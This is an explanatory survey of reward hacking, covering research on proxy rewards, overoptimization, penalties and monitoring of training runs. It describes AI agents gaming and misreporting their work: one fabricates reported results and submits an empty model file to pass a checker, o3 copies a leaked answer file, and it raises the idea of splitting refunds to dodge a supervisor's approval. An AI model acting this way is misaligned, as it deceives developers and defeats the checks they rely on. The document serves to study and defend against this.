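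### Passing the checks without doing the work

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a task in which an agent had to prepare data, train a model on it and report the model's performance. The submission checker looked only for three numbers in the report and a model file. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checker's code, made up plausible numbers and submitted them with an empty model file, and the submission passed.

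In another task, OpenAI's o3 had to search a large log for certain records. It found the benchmark's answer file and copied from it, using two tool calls instead of about eight. The answer was correct, so checking only the answer could not catch this. A cost term would even have rewarded the run for making fewer calls.

An agent can also satisfy a rule's wording but not its purpose. Suppose the refund checker forbids any payment above the agent's limit without a supervisor's approval. An agent can pass this check and avoid the supervisor by splitting a large refund into two payments, each below the limit. Tarek and Beheshti (2025) report a real case in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*. They required language models to reason through a medical question in a marked section before answering. One model wrote only a sentence naming the treatment in that section, and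 then gave its answer.

The cost term fails when the agent shifts its resource use to where the critic doesn't count it, for example by packing more calls into each step or passing work to a supervisor.

### When a proxy can be gamed

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition. Write J(π) for the average reward of policy π. A proxy is *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

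J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy score and makes the real outcome worse. A reward for a payment appearing in the database is hackable in this sense, because an agent that always pays without approval scores higher than one that declines, while the shop prefers the agent that declines.

The example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The numbers are the values of the three rooms, in that order.

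| Value to the owner | Reward to the robot | Hackable? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | no | |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | yes | The attic alone beats the other two rooms |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | no | |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | yes | The attic and bedroom beat the kitchen |

The two safe proxies are safe only if the robot never acts at random. In the first row, a robot that always cleans the attic and kitchen gets a reward of 1, and its work has a value of 2 to the owner. If it instead cleans the attic and bedroom on 60% of days and does nothing on the rest, its average reward rises to 1.2 but the average value falls to 1.2.

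Skalse and colleagues prove that if a proxy doesn't rank all policies exactly as the true goal does, some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true score. The only exception is a constant reward, which gives the agent nothing to learn from. Suppose the proxy and the goal agree on which policy is best and which is worst, and scale both so that these score 1 and 0. If they disagree about another policy, it might score 0.4 on the proxy and 0.6 on the goal. A policy that acts like the best one half the time and like the worst one otherwise scores 0.5 on both, so switching to it from the disputed policy raises the proxy and lowers the true score.

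The result applies to language models because they choose their words by random sampling. It still holds if the developer considers only policies that score nearly the maximum on the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones. It does not hold for a finite set of policies, for which some imperfect but unhackable proxy always exists. Choosing between five saved versions of an agent can therefore be safe where further training is not, although a developer can't tell from the theorem whether a particular proxy is safe.

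The definition is strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A reward counts as hackable if a harmful switch exists anywhere, even if training would never find it. Almost every practical reward is hackable by this definition, so developers can't use the label to identify which rewards are dangerous.

### Leaving out something that matters

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, identify conditions under which optimization is certain to do harm. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world and the proxy mentions only some of them. The main result needs four assumptions:

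- More of any attribute is better, but all attributes draw on the same limited resources.
- Returns diminish, so that pushing one attribute ever higher at the expense of another eventually stops being worthwhile.
- At least one attribute missing from the proxy can fall far enough to do serious damage.
- The agent keeps optimizing until the proxy is as high as it can go.

Under these assumptions, the person ends up worse off than at the start, whatever method the agent uses. The loss has no limit if the missing attribute can fall without limit.

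Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a content recommendation system. The designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being equally. The squares of their four amounts can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. The table shows one possible path from an invented starting point.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Total value |
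|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, and the total value rises with it at first, so a designer who checked only at the midpoint would conclude that the proxy worked. The final loss is small here because the agent gains nothing by pushing an attribute below zero.

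The assumption about shared resources is the one to check for a particular agent. If the refund reward ignores both politeness and cost, courteous messages don't lower the score, so the agent has no reason to drop them. Once the developer penalizes token use, courteous messages do lower the score, and training will gradually remove them. Real training also stops long before the proxy reaches its maximum, so the theorem describes the direction of training but can't predict how far a given run will get.

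One remedy in the model is for the agent to leave every unmentioned attribute as it found it, which is difficult if nobody has listed them. Another is for the person to revise the proxy regularly so that it always includes the attributes that currently matter most. This works if the agent wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often the person revises the proxy. If the agent might destroy an attribute missing from the proxy for a tiny gain, the only safe choice is to switch the agent off at once.

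### Wrong weights, concepts and scope

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested nine faulty proxies in simulations of traffic, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They trained networks of increasing size on each proxy and measured the true reward separately.

| Error | Example | Proxies tested | True reward fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | 4 | 1 |
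| Wrong concept | Average speed instead of commuting time | 4 | 3 |
| Wrong scope | Speed measured only near a junction | 1 | 1 |

In four of the five harmful cases, performance on the intended goal fell suddenly as the networks grew. In one of these, an agent controlled some of the cars joining a highway, and its reward was the average speed of traffic. Small networks learned to merge smoothly. Larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp so that the cars on the highway, which were more numerous, never had to slow down. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average commuting time because the people on the ramp remained stuck there.

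Proxies with the wrong weights did less harm than proxies that measured the wrong concept, which suggests that developers should check what a term measures before tuning its weight. But nine hand-picked proxies are weak evidence for a general rule, and one weighting in the Atari game that had seemed harmless also did damage when Pan and colleagues trained for longer instead of enlarging the network.

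The insulin case shows how a reward can omit a cost. The agent minimized a patient's medical risk, and larger networks did this better by giving more insulin. At the prices Pan and colleagues used, an emergency visit costs $1,350 and a unit of insulin $0.32, so a treatment costs more than it saves if it uses more than about 4,200 extra units for each visit it prevents. The larger networks' treatment was more expensive overall. Whether that counts as a failure depends on the patient, since someone who can afford the insulin may prefer the lower risk.

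In most of these environments, the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated across runs, even when optimizing the proxy did harm. So a developer can't show that training on the score is safe just by checking that high-scoring runs tend to be good.

The agents in these early experiments were small networks trained from scratch, but later work has found similar behavior in language models.

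### The turning point of each term

A reward term can be useful at first and harmful later. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found this with reward models, networks trained to predict human ratings. Beyond a certain point, language models that scored higher on the reward model did worse on a more trusted measure. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains that strong optimization pushes the policy beyond the behavior for which the proxy was reliable, so the policy systematically exploits small flaws in the proxy.

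In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) studied the same effect in a composite reward. They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One term of the reward measured how closely the reply's wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. They used an average of other text-quality scores as the true measure of quality. When they trained on either term alone, quality rose and then fell. They call the term's value at that peak its *proxy point*.

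The best values for the cost and legality terms were different when tuned together than when tuned separately. The refund agent shows why one would expect this. Rewarding shorter runs helps at first, because the agent cuts repeated look-ups. But if an approved payment takes 12 calls, the agent can go below 12 only by skipping steps such as the approval. How soon a stronger cost term does harm therefore depends on the legality term, since a reliable rule checker gives the agent a reason to keep the approval and look for savings elsewhere.

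This makes early stopping difficult, because one term may pass its peak while another is still useful. Moskovitz and colleagues instead hold each term at its own target. Their best method keeps the policy as close as possible to the original model, subject to

vᵢ = θᵢ for every term i,

where vᵢ is the term's average value and θᵢ is its proxy point. A multiplier between −1 and 1 enforces each target. It rewards the term while vᵢ is too low and penalizes it once vᵢ is too high. With a fixed positive weight, by contrast, the agent never has a reason to stop raising a term.

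This method produced better conversations than fixed weights and stayed more stable when training ran three times as long. Raising or lowering the targets by 10% made the results worse. Targets found for each term alone also did worse than targets that took the other term into account.

Finding the targets requires a trusted measure of quality and, in the basic method, several complete training runs. A variant searches for them during a single run but still needs the trusted measure. The evidence comes from one small model with two reward terms, and no human rated the conversations. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later applied the approach to a single reward based on a language model. It located the turning point in several runs and used the most conservative one.

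### How often agents game their checks

Thaman tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on office and programming tasks that they could complete honestly but that also offered shortcuts. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Each model attempted only 40 single tasks and 35 chains of up to seven tasks, so the 0% rate doesn't rule out occasional exploits.

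DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's architecture and initial training, exploited the checks in 0.6% of cases. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on examples and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. The comparison supports the view that training on rewards teaches models to game them, but the two models' later training differed in other ways too.

Automatic rules identified the exploits from logs of commands and file access. Thaman checked 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs by hand and found real exploits in 47 of the flagged runs and none of the unflagged ones. The rules could still miss exploits that nobody had anticipated.

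All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, on 20 hard problems from large software projects. Nearly every model at some point searched for the existing solution instead of working one out. The searches could not succeed because Gui had removed the later versions of the code and blocked the network. Gui's figures therefore count attempts and can't be compared with Thaman's rates. They also include some commands that an honest engineer might use, such as listing the installed libraries when repairing a build.

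Both studies found more gaming on harder tasks, where honest attempts earn the least reward. In Thaman's tests, models that almost never exploited the standard tasks exploited harder versions more often. A developer who tests an agent only on tasks it can easily solve will therefore underestimate the problem.

Gui believes that the models learned this habit in training environments that leaked the answers. That is plausible, but the study did not test it by training models. The habit may also have wider effects. Thaman cites a 2025 Anthropic study in which a model that learned to game coding tests went on to show deceptive and sabotage-like behavior in some other evaluations.

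### Adding penalties for gaming

The obvious response is to add a term that penalizes the gaming. Tarek and Beheshti did this for their medical models, with the reward

R = R_answer − 0.5 · P_leak − 0.3 · P_structure.

R_answer is 1 for a correct answer. P_leak measures how closely the reasoning section resembles phrases such as "the correct answer is", and applies only when the resemblance exceeds a threshold. P_structure is a fixed penalty for writing too much before that section. The table shows the share of answers with either fault for two models with 3 billion parameters.

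| Model and questions | Before training | Trained without penalties | Trained with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, same source as training | 60% | 23% | 5% |
| Qwen, new source | 57% | 45% | 20% |
| Llama, same source as training | 3% | 11% | 6% |
| Llama, new source | 30% | 32% | 36% |

The penalties clearly reduced both faults in Qwen. For Llama on new questions, the rate rose slightly, but with 200 questions per test, a four-point difference could be due to chance.

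The more serious problem is that the same detectors determined the penalties and measured the results. If a model learned to give away the answer in words unlike the listed phrases, its measured rate would fall without any improvement in its reasoning. The independent checks don't settle whether this happened. Two language models scored 50 answers for gaming, and their scores for the penalized Llama model had a correlation of zero. Human raters preferred that model's answers, but they compared them with answers from the untrained model, so their preference doesn't show what the penalties added. The experiment shows that penalties can suppress a fault the developer has already described, but it doesn't show whether the model replaced that fault with another.

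A broader judge is harder to evade than a list of phrases. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes earlier work that supplemented code checks with a preference model, or with a language model that judged whether the response met the instruction's intent. But running another model throughout training takes more memory and computing time, and the judge is also a proxy, with errors that training can exploit.

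Removing the opportunity to exploit the environment avoids that problem. Thaman's changes to the environment, such as hiding the files that contained answers, cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 88%, without lowering task success. With the answer file gone, o3 solved the log task honestly. Gui's results suggest that agents will keep looking for gaps after the developer has closed the known ones. In training, though, a search that finds no gap earns no reward, so it is no longer reinforced. Developers should therefore close gaps where possible and penalize faults that can't be blocked.

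### Monitoring a training run

Nobody can anticipate every exploit, so the developer also needs a way to notice when the reward stops tracking the goal. The table shows an invented training log for the refund agent, whose reward is the weighted sum 0.5S + 0.3L + 0.2E. The last column shows the share of the same runs that pass a stricter check that is not used in the reward.

| Training step | Reward | Payment made | Rule checker satisfied | Average calls | Passes stricter check |
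|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.59 | 50% | 80% | 20 | 45% |
| 200 | 0.74 | 70% | 90% | 16 | 62% |
| 400 | 0.83 | 80% | 95% | 12 | 70% |
| 600 | 0.90 | 90% | 97% | 8 | 61% |

**Logging each term separately** can reveal changes that the total hides. The total reward in this log shows only steady improvement, but the separate columns show that the average run fell to eight calls, which is worth investigating if approved refunds normally take 12. It also helps to log things the reward leaves out, such as the supervisor's time and customer complaints, because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model predicts that the agent will sacrifice them. But separate logs can't distinguish a gamed term from a real improvement, since an agent that splits payments improves all three terms at once.

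The developer also has to test the checkers themselves, and Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, describe a trap here. Suppose the developer tests the legality checker by how well it predicts overall success, which requires a run to be both legal and paid. A common measure is the AUC, the probability that the checker scores a random successful run above a random failed one, with ties counting half. If a share q of the failed runs were legal, even a perfect legality checker has an AUC of only

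1 − q/2.

As the agent learns to obey the rules, most of its remaining failures are legal but earn no reward, so q rises. The perfect checker scores 0.90 at q = 0.2 but only 0.55 at q = 0.9, barely better than guessing. In a test with school mathematics problems, an answer-format checker's score appeared to fall from 0.92 to 0.51 in this way, although the checker still recognized badly formatted answers almost perfectly.

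Retraining the checker on recent runs can ruin it, because those runs contain few violations to learn from. In Cieślak and Łubiński's experiment with heart recordings, retraining the checker on overall success made it worse and increased rule violations in every comparison. Developers can prevent this by keeping a fixed collection of illegal runs, testing the checker on them and including them whenever they retrain it. The collection still covers only the kinds of violation already found.

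**Developers can keep a stricter check outside the reward.** For refunds, a person might review a sample of cases from start to finish, including the emails and the supervisor's records. For tasks with computable answers, Thaman's grader recomputes the result on hidden data outside the agent's sandbox, and a separate score records whether the agent exploited anything. Developers can also plant loopholes. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) adds them to games so that code can detect their use with certainty, and *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) does the same for command-line tasks. Planted loopholes measure an agent's willingness to cheat, but they can't reveal loopholes the developer doesn't know about.

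A stricter check can also be wrong. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* points out that its trusted labels may differ from what people intend, for example when raters choose answers that only appear to match their intent. If an exploit raises both the reward and the held-out score, comparing them won't reveal it. And if the developer starts training on the held-out check, or repeatedly redesigns the reward to improve the held-out score, the check gradually becomes another target.

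Reviewers should read the top-scoring runs, because gaming raises scores and gamed runs collect there. Suppose 2% of runs game the checks and all of them get top marks, as do 20% of honest runs. Gamed runs then make up 9% of the top group, and reading 31 top-scoring runs gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Reaching the same chance with runs picked at random would take 149. Reviewers should look at actions before explanations. In Thaman's tests, 72% of exploit episodes included an explicit rationale, often one that presented the exploit as ordinary problem-solving. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) instructs its judge to score gaming from 0 to 10 based on what a response does, regardless of what it claims to do.

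Someone reading the logs will miss exploits that earn only moderate scores, anything the logs don't record, and harm that no single run reveals. For example, sending one refund to a supervisor may seem reasonable, and only the monthly total shows that the agent now refers every case.

**Developers should compare the reward with the stricter check throughout training.** In the invented log, the reward rises from 0.83 to 0.90 between steps 400 and 600, while the result on the stricter check falls from 70% to 61%. With 200 test cases at each step, the standard error of that fall is about five points, so it could still be chance. The developer should repeat the test on more cases before drawing a conclusion. Frequent tests are worthwhile because the change can be abrupt, as it was when Pan and colleagues enlarged their networks.

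An alternative that takes fewer resources is to compare the agent's actions with those of an earlier version that people have approved. Pan and colleagues tried this with three measures of difference on five sets of policies. The results varied widely, and every measure performed close to or below chance on at least one set. A policy that differs greatly from the approved version may be better, and a harmful policy may differ in only a few actions.

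**Stopping when reward and goal diverge.** The developer would return to the version from step 400, find out how later versions earned their extra reward, and fix the term or the environment before continuing. If only the cost term has passed its turning point, Moskovitz and colleagues' approach is to hold that term at its target and keep training on the others.

Stopping training at the best result on the stricter check doesn't remove the gaming the agent has already learned. At step 400, the agent made the payment in 80% of runs and the rule checker flagged only 5%, so at least 75% of runs passed both tests. Only 70% passed the stricter check, so in at least 5% of runs the agent satisfied both reward terms without handling the refund properly.
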